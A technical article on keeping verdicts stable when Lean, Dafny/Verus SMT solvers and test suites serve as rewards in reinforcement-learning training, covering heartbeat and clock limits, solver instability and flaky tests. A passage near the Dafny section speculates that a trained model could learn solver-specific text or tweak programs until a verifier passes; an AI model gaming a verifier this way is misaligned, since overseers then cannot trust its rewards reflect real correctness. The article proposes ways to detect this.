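When a proof exceeds the heartbeat limit, Lean's error message contains the words "(deterministic) timeout". "Deterministic" is a fair description with respect to server load, because a busy server delays Lean's allocations but does not normally increase their number. A proof that needs 150,000 heartbeats on an idle machine should therefore need about the same number on a busy one. The Lean Language Reference describes heartbeats only as "more deterministic across different hardware".

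Even a one-line definition can take 7 heartbeats on one run and 8 on the next. A change to Lean itself can also alter the heartbeat count. In *mathlib test build fails (8 instead of 7 heartbeats)*, Reichert (2025) describes adding two features to Lean that nothing in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, used. A Mathlib test then failed because a proof of a = a took 8 heartbeats instead of 7. Ullrich later wrote that tests of exact counts regularly break when developers try Mathlib with nightly versions of Lean. A difference of one heartbeat would change a verdict only for a proof that ends almost exactly at the limit.

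Changes in the library can matter much more. Morrison (2023), in *let's not crank maxHeartbeats as low as possible*, objected to Mathlib contributors' habit of giving a slow theorem the smallest limit that works, such as 1,643,256. A small change earlier in the library can then make the theorem fail, although its text is the same. Morrison recommended the smallest sufficient number of the form 2ᵏ × 200,000. Jireh Loreaux thought this could leave too much room and preferred a margin of 10–20%.

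Importing more of Mathlib can also turn a success into a timeout, as in Buzzard's example of an instance search that succeeded with some imports and timed out with more. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean tries instances in order of priority and, where priorities are equal, tries the most recent first. Extra imports can therefore add instances that Lean tries before the useful one, which may explain the timeout. A training harness should check every proof with the same imports as the reference environment, even if a smaller set would load faster.

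Upgrading Lean can also change what happens after a proof reaches the limit. Qian (2024), in *maxHeartbeats issue when migrating from v4.13.0 to v4.14.0*, was evaluating a proof search on thousands of test cases, with a limit of 51,200 heartbeats for each. The program caught timeouts and carried on under Lean 4.13.0, but under 4.14.0 the same code failed to catch the error and stopped. A correction in Lean caused the change, and using a different function to catch errors solved the problem. In a training loop that checks proofs in batches, such a change could leave the rest of a batch without verdicts after one slow proof times out.

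Parallel elaboration can make measured heartbeat counts too low. Recent versions of Lean can elaborate parts of a file on several threads, but the counter covers only one. Stoll's lemma appeared to use 336 heartbeats, but the count was 126,266 with parallel elaboration turned off by setting `Elab.async` to false. The fault was in the command that reports the count, and nothing in the discussion shows that the limit itself failed. But someone who relied on the first number would greatly underestimate how much computation the proof needs.

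Some reports have no established explanation. In *(deterministic) timeout*, Lavino (2024) wrote that unedited code that "used to run just fine" had begun to exceed the limit, and another user asked whether a definition it relied on had changed. In *timeouts*, Macbeth (2023) reported that an editor session crashed with a heartbeat error although the branch seemed to compile. In *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases*, Robert (2025) received an error message showing a limit of 200,000, despite setting 1 million on the command line and 1 billion in the file. Someone wondered whether Lean had divided the limit by five, which would fit the first setting but not the second, and the discussion ended without an answer.

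These reports show that a heartbeat limit is repeatable only within a pinned environment. A team that upgrades Lean or Mathlib can expect some slow proofs to start exceeding the limit and others to start finishing within it. The reports don't show that hardware alone changes the heartbeat count, because none of them compares the same file, versions and options on two kinds of processor.

Small differences in a proof's text can greatly change how many heartbeats it uses. In *count_heartbeats bug*, Commelin (2024) posted two proofs of one lemma that apply the same theorem in slightly different notation. One used 146,454 heartbeats and the other 762. Both pass under the default limit, but a limit of 100,000 would accept only the second. Any limit therefore also trains the model to prefer proofs that use fewer heartbeats.

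### What a clock limit adds

A wall-clock limit catches everything the heartbeat limit misses, including a tactic that never calls `checkSystem`, a slow kernel check and a hung process. But it also makes the verdict on a slow proof depend on the processor and on whatever else is running.

How often a proof reaches the time limit before the heartbeat limit depends on how the two limits compare. Stoll's lemma gives a very rough rate for converting between them. It took 126,266 heartbeats, and its two slow parts took 7.8 seconds, which works out to about 16,000 heartbeats per second. Other proofs and machines will have quite different rates. The table applies the rate from Stoll's lemma to harnesses from 2026 whose published descriptions give both limits.

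| Harness | Heartbeat limit | Clock limit | Time to reach the heartbeat limit at 16,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Yun, training | none in the sample prompt | 15 s | – |
| *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* | 400,000 | 120 s | 25 s |
| Milikic and colleagues, labelling proofs | 800,000 | 180 s | 50 s |

At this rate, a single theorem would reach the heartbeat limit before the time limit unless the machine slowed down by a factor of almost 5 in the second harness or more than 3.6 in the third. The margin is smaller for a submission with several lemmas, because the heartbeat count restarts for each lemma while the clock keeps running.

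The sample prompt in Kim and Yun's paper begins with Lean code that sets `maxHeartbeats` to 0, which leaves only the 15-second time limit and the separate limit on instance search to stop a long elaboration. The proofs they print from ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, do not contain that line, so Lean's default of 200,000 applied to them unless the harness set the option elsewhere. Two benchmarks in one paper can thus have different limits because of a line in the header.

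Clock limits can stay reliable even when processors are heavily used. During the International Mathematical Olympiad, Harmonic ran Lean on nearly 500,000 processors at 95–100% utilization, but its router's queue keeps checks from competing for cores. Its machines are also *preemptible*, meaning the cloud provider charges less for them but can take them back at any time. When that happens, the router sends the interrupted check to another machine. The harness has to restart the clock for the new attempt, or the lost work would count against the proof.

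A limit on processor time is a possible compromise. It excludes time spent waiting for a core, which removes most of the effect in the overloaded server example. But a slower processor still does less work per second, and processor time adds up across threads, so parallel elaboration can reach the limit before that much wall-clock time has passed.

### The Kim and Yun timeout experiment

Kim and Yun tested directly how the clock limit affects the trained model, comparing limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds per proof. They trained STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter prover, on 10,000 random samples from a collection of 3.26 million proofs. For each theorem the model wrote four proofs of at most 1,024 tokens each, without reasoning in ordinary language, and Lean 4.9.0-rc1 checked them. The reward combined the verdict on the whole proof with smaller scores for individual tactics. They evaluated the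 resulting models on ProofNet and on MiniF2F, a benchmark that includes olympiad problems.

The model trained with a 5-second limit did much worse than those trained with 10, 15 or 30 seconds. The 15-second limit gave the best balance, and on some measures the models trained with 10 or 15 seconds beat the one trained with 30.

At 5 seconds, too few proofs earned a reward, which is a serious problem with groups of four. If the model writes a correct proof 30% of the time and a short limit rejects half of the correct ones, the chance that none of the four proofs earns the main reward rises from 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% to 0.85⁴ ≈ 52%. In those groups, comparing whole proofs gives the model nothing to learn from.

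The advantage of 10 or 15 seconds over 30 is more surprising, since the longer limit should wrongly reject fewer proofs. Kim and Yun attribute it to short limits discarding very complex proofs, which pushes the model toward shorter and more efficient ones. They hypothesize that this style carries over better to new problems. They expect the effect to be stronger in their setting because the model writes only Lean code, and longer code takes more time to check and has more places for an error.

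This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. With 64 attempts per problem, training at 15 seconds raised the share of MiniF2F problems solved only from 56.7% to 59.2% and left the share for ProofNet almost unchanged (19.1% to 19.0%). The differences between the three better limits are therefore probably small, and training with a different seed could change their order. The evaluation limit may matter too. If it was also 15 seconds, a model trained with a 30-second limit could have learned correct proofs that were too slow for the test. Training with a generous limit and a separate penalty for long proofs would test the explanation more directly.

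The experiment also doesn't measure how often verdicts change between runs, because Kim and Yun varied the limit and measured the final model but did not check the same proofs twice. A 5-second limit rejects some correct proofs on every run and others only when the machine is slow, and the final scores combine the two effects. The 15-second limit is also specific to their hardware, since a processor twice as fast would do the same work in 7.5 seconds.

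These results are compatible with the finding by Milikic and colleagues that more than half of the timed-out proofs with a known outcome were valid. Training with a limit that rejects many correct proofs can still produce a good model, if the team doesn't mind losing those proofs. A team that wants this pressure toward concise proofs can set a low heartbeat limit, because server load is much less likely to affect which proofs pass than it is with a time limit.

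### Choosing the two limits

This example, with invented figures, sets a heartbeat limit that normally decides the verdict and a clock limit that only catches hangs. On an idle machine, Lean uses 8,000 heartbeats per second, so the 40-second proof from the first section takes 320,000 heartbeats.

The team first measures how many heartbeats its model's proofs need. It checks 2,000 stored outputs with `maxHeartbeats` set to 0, parallel elaboration turned off and a clock limit of 600 seconds. The instance-search limit stays at 20,000 because the team intends to use the same limit in training. Lean accepts 900 of the outputs, and in 891 of these, no command uses more than 320,000 heartbeats.

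A 20% margin above 320,000 gives 384,000, and Morrison's rule gives 400,000. The team picks 400,000. Four of the 900 valid proofs in the sample contain a command that needs more, so this limit falsely rejects about 0.4% of them. The team can use the same measurements to estimate how many proofs any other limit would reject, without another run. This would work for a clock limit only if the load stayed the same.

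The margin helps less in training than in Mathlib, where it protects a known theorem from later changes. New proofs arrive all the time in training, and some will finish close to any limit the team sets. Raising the limit helps only if fewer proofs finish near the new one, and the team needs to repeat the measurement as the model changes.

Next, the team limits the whole submission. Ten lemmas of 300,000 heartbeats each would stay under the limit for a single command but together take 375 seconds even on an idle machine, and the verdict might then depend on the wall-clock limit. The harness therefore adds up the heartbeats of all commands and rejects a submission that uses more than 800,000. To make the sum reliable, the team keeps parallel elaboration off during training too, which slows some checks.

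The team sets the clock limit last. At 8,000 heartbeats per second, 800,000 heartbeats take 100 seconds, and the slowest kernel check in the sample took another 20. The team multiplies the 120-second total by four and sets the limit to 480 seconds, with the clock starting after Lean has loaded its libraries. On a server that runs at half speed, the 40-second proof takes 80 seconds and passes, whereas the original 60-second limit would have stopped it. Even the slowest submission that the heartbeat limits allow would take about 240 seconds on that server.

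A loose clock limit adds little processor time when hangs are rare. If one check in 1,000 hangs and occupies a worker for 480 seconds, that adds 0.48 seconds to the average check. If checks normally average 5 seconds, this is about 10% more processor time. If hangs are ten times as common, they take up roughly as much time as all the normal checks, and finding the cause is better than shortening the limit.

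When a proof reaches its wall-clock limit, the harness should kill the operating-system process rather than only ask Lean to cancel. In the discussion that Commelin started, a command that removed the heartbeat limit left threads occupying about half a computer's cores for minutes, and other users reported copies that Lean could not cancel. A leftover process like that would slow the next proofs on the same machine.

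The log should also record whether a proof check was stopped by the heartbeat limit or the clock limit. A heartbeat stop is a repeatable rejection under the team's own rules. Clock stops should be rare, and a sudden increase in them suggests overloaded machines or a tactic whose work isn't counted in heartbeats.

Finally, the team makes sure that the limits apply. The harness writes the options into the file header and rejects outputs that would change them. It also regularly checks two control proofs, one that needs 300,000 heartbeats and should pass, and one that needs 500,000 and should fail. If both pass, something has raised or removed the limit, and if both fail, Lean may be using its default of 200,000, as in Robert's case.

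## Getting stable verdicts from SMT-based program verifiers

A counted limit makes a Lean verdict largely independent of how busy the machine is. Program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus can use a counted limit too, but their SMT solver may still prove one version of a program correct within a second and fail on an equivalent version with different variable names or a different order of declarations. Fixing the seed and the limit makes each verdict repeatable, but the two verdicts may still differ.

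### From a Dafny loop to a solver query

The array-search method from the first section, which Ma and colleagues use to illustrate their training tasks, is small enough to follow all the way to the solver. If p is the position that the method returns, its loop is:

```
while p < a.Length
  invariant 0 <= p <= a.Length
  invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < p ==> a[k] != x
{
  if a[p] == x { return; }
  p := p + 1;
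}
```

The second invariant is that x does not occur before position p. Dafny must prove that it holds when the loop starts, that each pass keeps it true, and that the method's specification follows when the method returns.

To prove that a pass keeps the invariant true, Dafny considers an arbitrary pass. It may assume that the invariant held at the start and that position p does not hold x, since otherwise the method would have returned. It must show that no position before p + 1 holds x. It does this by giving the solver the assumptions together with the opposite claim, that some position w before p + 1 does hold x. In SMT-LIB, the usual input language of SMT solvers, a simplified query without its declarations is:

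```
(assert (and (<= 0 p) (< p n)))
(assert (forall ((k Int))
  (! (=> (and (<= 0 k) (< k p)) (not (= (item k) x)))
     :pattern ((item k)))))
(assert (not (= (item p) x)))
(assert (and (<= 0 w) (< w (+ p 1)) (= (item w) x)))
```

The obligation holds if no values satisfy all four assertions. If w is smaller than p, the second assertion with k = w contradicts the fourth, and if w equals p, the third contradicts the fourth. The solver therefore returns `unsat`, short for unsatisfiable, and Dafny counts the obligation as proved.

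*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a small SMT solver for program verification and works through a similar query from Verus. One part of the solver chooses which case to try, such as w < p. Another does the arithmetic, for example deducing that an integer w with p ≤ w < p + 1 must be p. A third decides which values to substitute into the `forall` statement, which is the hard part because k can be any integer. The full Verus query for this example is about 6,000 lines long because Verus adds axioms about vectors and other standard types. The solver has to find the few useful substitutions among all these axioms.

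### Where order and chance enter the search

The `:pattern` line in the query guides the substitutions. When the term `item w` appears, it matches the pattern `item k`, so the solver tries k = w. This method is called *E-matching*. Each substitution can create new terms that match patterns again, so the process might never end. Solvers therefore limit how long such a chain can become.

Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, found that this limit can make the outcome depend on the order of the search. Their example starts with three statements about a function f:

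- f(0) > 0
- f(3) < 0
- f(x + 1) > f(x) for every x

Substituting 0, 1 and 2 for x gives f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0, which contradicts f(3) < 0. The solver tracks the chain with *generation numbers*. Terms in the original query have generation 0, and each substitution adds 1, so f(1) has generation 1 and f(2) has generation 2. With a generation limit of 3, the solver can still derive the last inequality, f(3) > f(2), and return `unsat`.

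Now suppose the query also contains a rule that leads directly from f(0) to f(2), but adds 3 to the generation because using it takes a lot of computation. If the solver reaches f(2) by this shortcut first, f(2) has generation 3. The last step would raise the generation to 4, so the solver blocks it and returns `unknown`, even though the query is the same as when the solver takes the longer route first.

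The text of a query influences which of these paths the solver takes. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that solvers already avoid most accidental randomness by using deterministic data structures and algorithms. On a single thread, the remaining variation comes mainly from the rules of thumb that choose the next case to try. These rules typically break ties by the order in which declarations and assertions appear. If a programmer moves or renames a function, the verifier may write the query in another order, and the solver may start with another case. One different choice can greatly change how long the search takes, because the search can take exponential time in the worst case.

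Changing the random seed directly changes some of these choices, and a new solver version can change the rules for making them. If the text, seed, options and version all stay the same, a single-threaded solver should normally repeat its search exactly. Rerunning it on identical text is therefore a weak test of how it handles an equivalent program written differently.

### "Unknown", timeouts and Z3's counted limit

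An `unknown` result means that the solver stopped under its own rules without reaching an answer, and a timeout means that the harness stopped it. According to Cebeci and colleagues, a solver working on quantified statements returns `unknown` when it tries too few substitutions and times out when it tries too many. Neither outcome proves the program wrong, but a training loop can't simply ignore `unknown`, because wrong programs often produce it too. The solver may find no contradiction and still be unable to confirm that a real counterexample exists.

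An `unknown` caused by a generation limit will recur on any machine with the same query and settings, unlike a wall-clock timeout.

Z3 can also limit the solver's work instead of its running time. The `rlimit` option sets a maximum for an internal counter that goes up as the solver works, and Z3 stops and returns `unknown` when it reaches that maximum. Dafny offers this limit as `--resource-limit` and Verus as `--rlimit`. As with Lean's heartbeats, time spent waiting for a processor does not count toward the limit. The harness still needs a loose time limit, because the counter leaves out the verifier's own work, such as parsing the program and writing the query.

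A counted limit removes the effect of server load but not solver instability. One of two equivalent programs may stay under the limit on every run while the other exceeds it on every run, as with the two Lean proofs that Commelin posted. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes the feedback from Lean, Dafny and Verus as "binary, automatic, and deterministic". For Dafny and Verus, "deterministic" is a fair description of the feedback on one exact text under a counted limit, but not under a clock limit, and it does not imply that two texts with the same meaning will get the same verdict.

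The time limit matters even for programs that people have already verified. Shah and colleagues ran several solvers on 4,086 Verus queries. With a 10-second limit, cvc5 solved 90.5% of them, and Z3, when it also had to write out its proofs, solved 82.7%. With a 60-second limit, cvc5 solved 95.3% and Z3, still writing out its proofs, solved 97.7%. A team that compared the two at only one limit could easily choose the wrong solver for another.

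### How often equivalent queries get different answers

The standard test for solver instability comes from *Mariposa* (2023), a tool and study by Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues. For each query, Mariposa generates variants with the same meaning by changing the solver's random seed, shuffling the assertions, or renaming the variables. It then runs the solver on each variant, for up to 60 seconds by default, and records how many are solved.

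*Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) uses a simplified form of Mariposa's definition. A query is unsolvable if the solver succeeds on fewer than 5% of its variants, stable if it succeeds on more than 95%, and unstable in between. A statistical test guards against classing a query as unstable because of a few chance results.

Zhou and colleagues applied Mariposa to 17,043 queries from six verification projects, which took more than three million solver runs and about 578 days of processor time. Overall, 2.6% of the queries were unstable, and in the worst project 5.0% were. Upgrading the solver often made a project less stable.

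These rates are per query, and a program can produce many queries. If each query independently had a 2.6% chance of being unstable, a program with ten queries would have a 23% chance of containing at least one unstable query. Unstable queries probably cluster in difficult programs, so the true figure may be lower, but it will still be higher than the per-query rate.

The six projects were also published work, and their developers had already edited the programs until verification succeeded. A program fresh from a language model has not been edited this way, so its queries could well be less stable. The instability rate also depends on the verifier and the project. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (Bai, Hawblitzel and Lattuada, 2025) reports a Mariposa instability rate of only 0.34% for Splinter, a key-value store that its developers are verifying with Verus. One reason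 may be that Verus, by default, gives the solver fewer general facts about collections than Dafny does.

Evans and colleagues measured instability in other kinds of queries. They ran Z3 and cvc5 on 60,000 variants of queries from three sources: bounded model checkers, which look for reachable errors in a finite model of a program; symbolic execution, which represents a program's behavior as formulas; and the 2025 SMT solver competition. To make the variants, they only reordered the assertions and gave the variables standard names. From each source they took a random selection of queries and a "hard" selection of queries on which at least one of the two solvers had timed out.

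| Source | Z3, hard | Z3, random | cvc5, hard | cvc5, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | 29% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Solver competition | 14% | 5% | 12% | 6% |
| Symbolic execution | 1% | 0% | 7% | 9% |

The table gives the share of unstable queries. Z3 was unstable on 29% of the hard model-checking queries and 8% of the random ones, although shuffling assertions is only one of Mariposa's three changes. The difference is probably somewhat inflated, because many of the hard queries were chosen for having timed out once, so they are likely to include queries close to the time limit.

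Evans and colleagues found separate evidence that instability rises with difficulty. Among queries where every variant finished, the standard deviation of the run times divided by their mean was clearly larger for queries with a longer average run time. The pattern does not hold for queries that are too hard for the solver in any order. On the hard symbolic-execution queries, cvc5 solved only 12% of the variants on average, so many queries counted as unsolvable and few as unstable.

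For a training loop, the risky queries are those that the solver can prove within the limit in some orders but not in others. Evans and colleagues used limits of up to twenty minutes, and they note that a query may look stable at that limit but vary enough to be unstable at a shorter one. A training loop with a limit of 30 or 60 seconds may therefore have a different, and possibly larger, set of unstable queries.

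### What a more stable version of Z3 changed

Cebeci and colleagues changed how Z3 assigns generation numbers. In the earlier example, the new method keeps the lower generation for f(2) once the solver has found both paths, so the shortcut no longer blocks the proof. They tested the change on 60 Mariposa queries, mostly from Dafny projects, that had been selected for their instability. They ran each original query and 99 variants of it with a 60-second limit. Five queries caused memory crashes or errors from malformed input, so the results cover 55 queries and 5,500 runs.

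They built three versions of the change. The last column below is the remainder after subtracting unknown results and timeouts from the 5,500 runs.

| Version of Z3 | Queries with both `unsat` and `unknown` results | Unknown | Timeouts | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 27 | 489 | 1,813 | 3,198 (58%) |
| First version, discarded | 6 | 25 | 2,399 | 3,076 (56%) |
| Second version | 4 | 25 | 1,867 | 3,608 (66%) |
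| Final version | 4 | 29 | 1,779 | 3,692 (67%) |

The first version cut the number of unstable queries from 27 to 6. It also removed 464 unknown results but added 586 timeouts, raising the total from 1,813 to 2,399, so Z3 proved 122 fewer variants than before. This would have been a bad change for a reward that gives 0 for both unknown results and timeouts. More of the remaining failures would also have depended on the speed and load of the machine.

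The trade-off was avoidable. The first version was slow because it searched groups of equivalent terms for the lowest generation number. The final version stores this number for each group, so it has slightly fewer timeouts than the original Z3. It has been part of Z3 since version 5.0.

The study's 94% reduction in instability covers only queries for which some variants return `unsat` and others return `unknown`. It excludes queries that alternate between `unsat` and a timeout, although these would produce an equally unstable reward. Under the final version, 32% of runs still timed out, and the totals don't show how many of these timeouts came from queries that time out only in some orders. Mariposa chose these queries for their instability, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary programs.

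### How a training system treats a stopped solver

Ma and colleagues trained models on Dafny and Nagini programs, and limited each verifier call to 30 seconds of clock time for Dafny and 90 seconds for Nagini. If a call exceeded its limit, the environment reported to the model that the program had failed to verify. They also limited the solver's memory.

Their reward gives a program a score between 0 and 1 for the proof obligations it meets, plus a bonus of 2 if it verifies completely without changing the specification or using a forbidden shortcut. A fully verified program therefore scores between 2 and 3. If the solver times out on the same program, the program loses the bonus and scores at most 1. The partial score makes the differences between failed attempts more gradual, but most of the reward still depends on the solver finishing.

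Nagini has the longer limit because it translates each program through another verification system and has to start a Java virtual machine. To avoid repeating this startup, the environment keeps Nagini processes running between calls, which makes each call roughly ten times faster. But if a process crashes, restarting it could use up much of the next program's 90 seconds unless the clock starts only after Nagini is ready.

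Ma and colleagues describe their environment as deterministic for a given program except for verifier timeouts. A counted limit for the solver would remove much of this variation, at least for Dafny. Another option is to raise the timeout moderately. This may add little to training time, because verifier calls run while the model is generating other answers, and Ma and colleagues found that lowering the timeout did not shorten a training step. The effect depends on how many calls use the extra time.

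They use Verus only to evaluate models trained on Dafny, and they state no time limit for it. For all three verifiers, as for Lean, the log should distinguish runs that stopped at a counted resource limit, runs that stopped at a time limit, and runs that returned `unknown` for another reason.

### Can a model learn text that only suits the solver?

Suppose eight correct answers to one programming problem use the same algorithm and invariants but different variable names and lemma order. If Z3 times out on one answer because of its lemma order, the rewards are seven ones and a zero. GRPO then gives the seven accepted programs an advantage of about +0.38 each and the rejected one about −2.65. The update makes the whole rejected text less probable, including its correct invariants.

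If one order helps the solver in one program and the opposite order helps in the next, such updates will mostly cancel out and add noise. But if a coding habit helps Z3 in many programs, reinforcement learning can reward it consistently, which may be useful. For example, an extra assertion can introduce the term that the solver needs for a substitution, and experienced Dafny programmers write such assertions too. Declaring functions in an order that suits one release of Z3 would be less useful, because it could stop working after an upgrade.

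The claim that models learn such habits is an inference from how solvers break ties and how policy gradients work. The solver studies did not train any models, and Ma and colleagues did not compare equivalent programs to look for this effect. A fixed seed does not prevent models from learning these habits and might make them easier to learn, because the same irrelevant detail would have the same effect every time.

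An agent that can submit several programs could also learn to make small changes until the solver succeeds, even if its first program was already correct. In Ma and colleagues' environment, an episode lasts up to 20 turns and keeps the best submission. Resubmitting an unchanged program returns the stored result and incurs a penalty of 0.25. But if the agent renames a variable after a timeout, the program has new content, so the verifier runs again.

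In the same environment, a separately trained model also replaces the proof annotations in many programs, and the episode keeps the better of the two versions' scores. In 165 of 1,589 evaluation episodes, the agent's own program failed but the version with new annotations verified. Ma and colleagues conclude that the second model completed proofs that lacked annotations. This is probably right in most cases, but some of the programs could have verified just because the solver received a different text. Verifying several equivalent copies of the original program would help separate the two explanations.

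A team needs no further training run to test whether a model has learned to fit its programs to the solver. It takes a few hundred programs from an early and a late stage of training and makes ten equivalent copies of each, renaming variables and reordering independent declarations. It then verifies the originals and the copies with the same seed and limit. The comparison should include every program that verifies in at least one form, because a sample of accepted originals would favor the original text. If 90% of both originals and copies verified early in training, but 97% of originals and 88% of copies verified later, the later model would be writing its programs in forms that suit this particular solver configuration.

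Renaming may have no effect in this test if the verifier already assigns its own names to variables in the query. In that case, the order of declarations is the more important part of the test. The copies can also reveal instability that ordinary reruns can't, because an original that passes twice may fail in six of its ten equivalent copies.

### Choosing remedies

Pinning the verifier and solver versions is the easiest remedy, but it keeps any instability in those versions, so the choice of version matters. Zhou and colleagues found that upgrades often made projects less stable, but the change in Z3 5.0 removed most of the unknown results in Cebeci and colleagues' test. A team should compare versions on equivalent copies of its own stored programs rather than assume that the newest or oldest is the most stable.

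*Input normalization* aims to remove differences in naming and order between equivalent queries. Amrollahi and colleagues wrote a program that sorts a query's assertions by their structure, gives the variables standard names, and sorts again. Ideally, every variant of a query would become the same text. They show that achieving this perfectly is possible but at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure, a problem with no known fast general solution, so their practical method is approximate.

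They tested it on ten variants each of 16,620 queries from Mariposa's collection. In the three groups of Dafny queries, the ten variants were still all different after normalization, but the share of identical lines rose from less than 1% to between 82% and 88%. The variation in Z3's performance fell by 15% to 77%, depending on the group, and its average performance changed by only a few percent. In one group of F\* queries, however, the variation fell by less than 3%, and the average penalized run time, which counts an unsolved query as twice the time limit, rose by 19%.

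These results are encouraging for Dafny, but they do not directly measure how many verdicts became stable. Amrollahi and colleagues added up the run times of all queries in a group and compared the totals for the ten variants. If one query became faster and another slower, the total could stay the same even if both verdicts changed. A team considering normalization should count changed verdicts for individual programs.

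Another approach is to randomly reorder the assertions and rename the symbols in every query before solving it. Two programs that differ only in order and naming would then have the same acceptance probability, so a model could gain nothing by preferring one of them. Individual verdicts become less repeatable, but a persistent error on one program text becomes a random error that averages out over many samples. With normalization, the solver may reject every equivalent program every time if the standard form of the query happens to be slow to solve.

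*Context pruning* removes facts that a proof does not need. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (2024), Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues attribute 78% of the instability in existing sets of program-verification queries to irrelevant context. Their tool, SHAKE, uses the structure of a query to filter it out. Pruning therefore looks like the most promising way to address the cause of instability, at least in verifiers like Dafny that send the solver many general axioms.

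Pruning can remove a fact that the proof needs. Bai and colleagues give a simple example in Verus, a lemma stating that a sequence contains the number 3 after a program appends 3 to it. Verification fails with Verus's default facts but succeeds after the programmer imports one more fact about appending to sequences. Verus can report which imported facts a successful proof probably used, so a programmer can start with a large set and then remove the facts that aren't in the report.

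For training, keeping only the facts that the reference solution uses would be risky, since a model may find a correct proof that relies on others. It is safer to choose one set of facts for each problem, check that several different solutions verify with it, and use the same set for every answer in a group. If the model chose its own imports, it could add a large library that slows the solver down, and differences in imports would affect the comparison between answers.

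Repairing individual statements is more precise but harder to automate as part of the reward computation. *Cazamariposas* (Zhou, Shah and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that diagnoses specific instability failures and suggests repairs. If a harness applied such a repair to a model's program, the model would be rewarded for a program it did not write. The tool seems better suited to shared parts of the environment, such as library axioms that cause timeouts in many answers, because one repair there can help the whole training set.

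Running the solver with several seeds works even when nobody knows the cause of a failure. If the solver is sound, a single `unsat` is a proof, so the harness can accept an obligation as soon as any run succeeds. Shuffled copies of the query can serve the same purpose. Evans and colleagues estimate that choosing a better order could reduce Z3's run time on hard model-checking queries by as much as 38% on average. Nobody knows the best order in advance, but running a few in parallel and stopping at the first success would capture some of this gain, though it would require more processors.

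Extra runs also raise the chance that a solver bug makes the verifier accept a wrong program. Z3 has more than 500,000 lines of code, and Shah and colleagues cite work that found bugs in existing solvers. Their own solver, Sundance, writes a proof for every `unsat` result, which a separate program can check. A harness could store this proof with the verdict, so a later check would not need to repeat the search or depend on the seed. Sundance solved only 73.7% of the Dafny queries in their test, so it could confirm some acceptances, but using it alone would reject many correct programs.

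It is reasonable to pin the versions first, then replace the time limit with a counted limit, and then measure how often equivalent copies of stored programs get different verdicts. If the rate is well below 1%, further measures may not be worth the effort. If it is several percent, the next step depends on the pattern of failures. Failures tied to a few library facts call for pruning or repair, and failures that change with the order of declarations call for shuffling or normalization. Extra seeds are best kept for queries that end in `unknown` or reach the counted limit, because the solver has already proved the others.

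## Running test suites with flaky tests and container limits

A test suite's verdicts may seem easier to repeat than a solver's because it runs the program directly instead of searching for a proof. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, says test rewards have "zero noise" because the same code gets the same reward every time. The training guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) says the same of checking programs in general, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a family of language models, calls compiler errors and test results "deterministic rewards".

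The claim is true only if every run starts from the same state and the program and its tests always do the same thing from that state. The result must also not depend on anything outside the container, and no run can come near a time or memory limit. Testing a sorting function on ten fixed lists with a one-minute limit meets these conditions, but tests of a web server or a database often don't.

### Why a test can fail on correct code

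Timing is a common cause. This test starts a computation in a second thread, waits a tenth of a second and checks the result:

```python
def test_worker():
    results = []
    worker = Thread(target=lambda: results.append(compute()))
    worker.start()
    time.sleep(0.1)
    assert results == [42]
```

If `compute` takes 20 milliseconds, the test passes on an idle machine. On a busy machine, the thread may have to wait for a processor core, so the list may still be empty when the test checks it. Replacing the `sleep` line with `worker.join()` fixes the test because `join` waits until the thread has finished.

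A correct program can fail because of a time limit on the whole test suite, even if it uses no threads. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reward function that runs pytest, a Python testing tool, and returns 0.0 if the run takes more than 3 seconds, including the time to start Python and load the tests. If a correct solution takes 1.2 seconds on an idle machine, it gets zero reward when the machine slows the run by more than a factor of 2.5. The textbook calls the function a teaching skeleton and warns that a production system needs more, but people do copy such code.

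Some tests depend on the order in which they run:

```python
cache = {}

def test_store():
    cache["user"] = "Ada"
    assert len(cache) == 1

def test_starts_empty():
    assert len(cache) == 0
```

The second test always fails in the order shown because the first leaves an entry in the cache, but both pass if the order is reversed. The order can change when a harness shuffles the tests, runs only some of them or divides them among several processes.

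Random inputs make a test flaky when a rare value breaks it. A fixed seed makes the values repeatable for one program, but another correct program that draws one extra random number will get different values from then on. Python also changes how it hashes strings each time it starts, so a set of strings can come out in a different order, and a test that compares the printed set with a fixed text passes only sometimes. Setting the environment variable `PYTHONHASHSEED` to a fixed number prevents this. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for training coding agents by replaying parts of their attempts, lists set order, hash randomization, time zones and network access among the sources of instability in its tasks.

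Verdicts that depend on the date are harder to detect by rerunning tests. Suppose a test uses a security certificate that expires at the end of 2026. It passes on every run until then and fails on every run afterwards, so two runs in the same week agree. Setting the container's clock to a fixed date keeps the verdict the same.

A test that downloads something depends on an external server. Blocking the network makes such a test repeatable, but it may then fail every time. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran 1,929 stored evaluations of agents' patches in containers without network access. Nine verdicts changed because the tests for two of the tasks fetch an external web address. Li, Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by recording the web traffic while the reference solution runs and replaying it during training. If a correct program sends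 a different request, no recording matches it, and they exclude the task.

Whether a test suite stays within its memory limit can depend on the machine's number of processor cores, because some test programs start one worker per core. A suite that fits into 8 gigabytes on a machine with 4 cores may need more on one with 64. In another experiment by Ding and colleagues, four JavaScript tasks from one project had incomplete results because their test workers exceeded an 8-gibibyte limit.

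### How the errors of many tests combine

A patch usually counts as correct only if every test passes. If a correct program must pass n tests, and each fails spuriously with probability f independently of the others, the chance that the suite rejects the program is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

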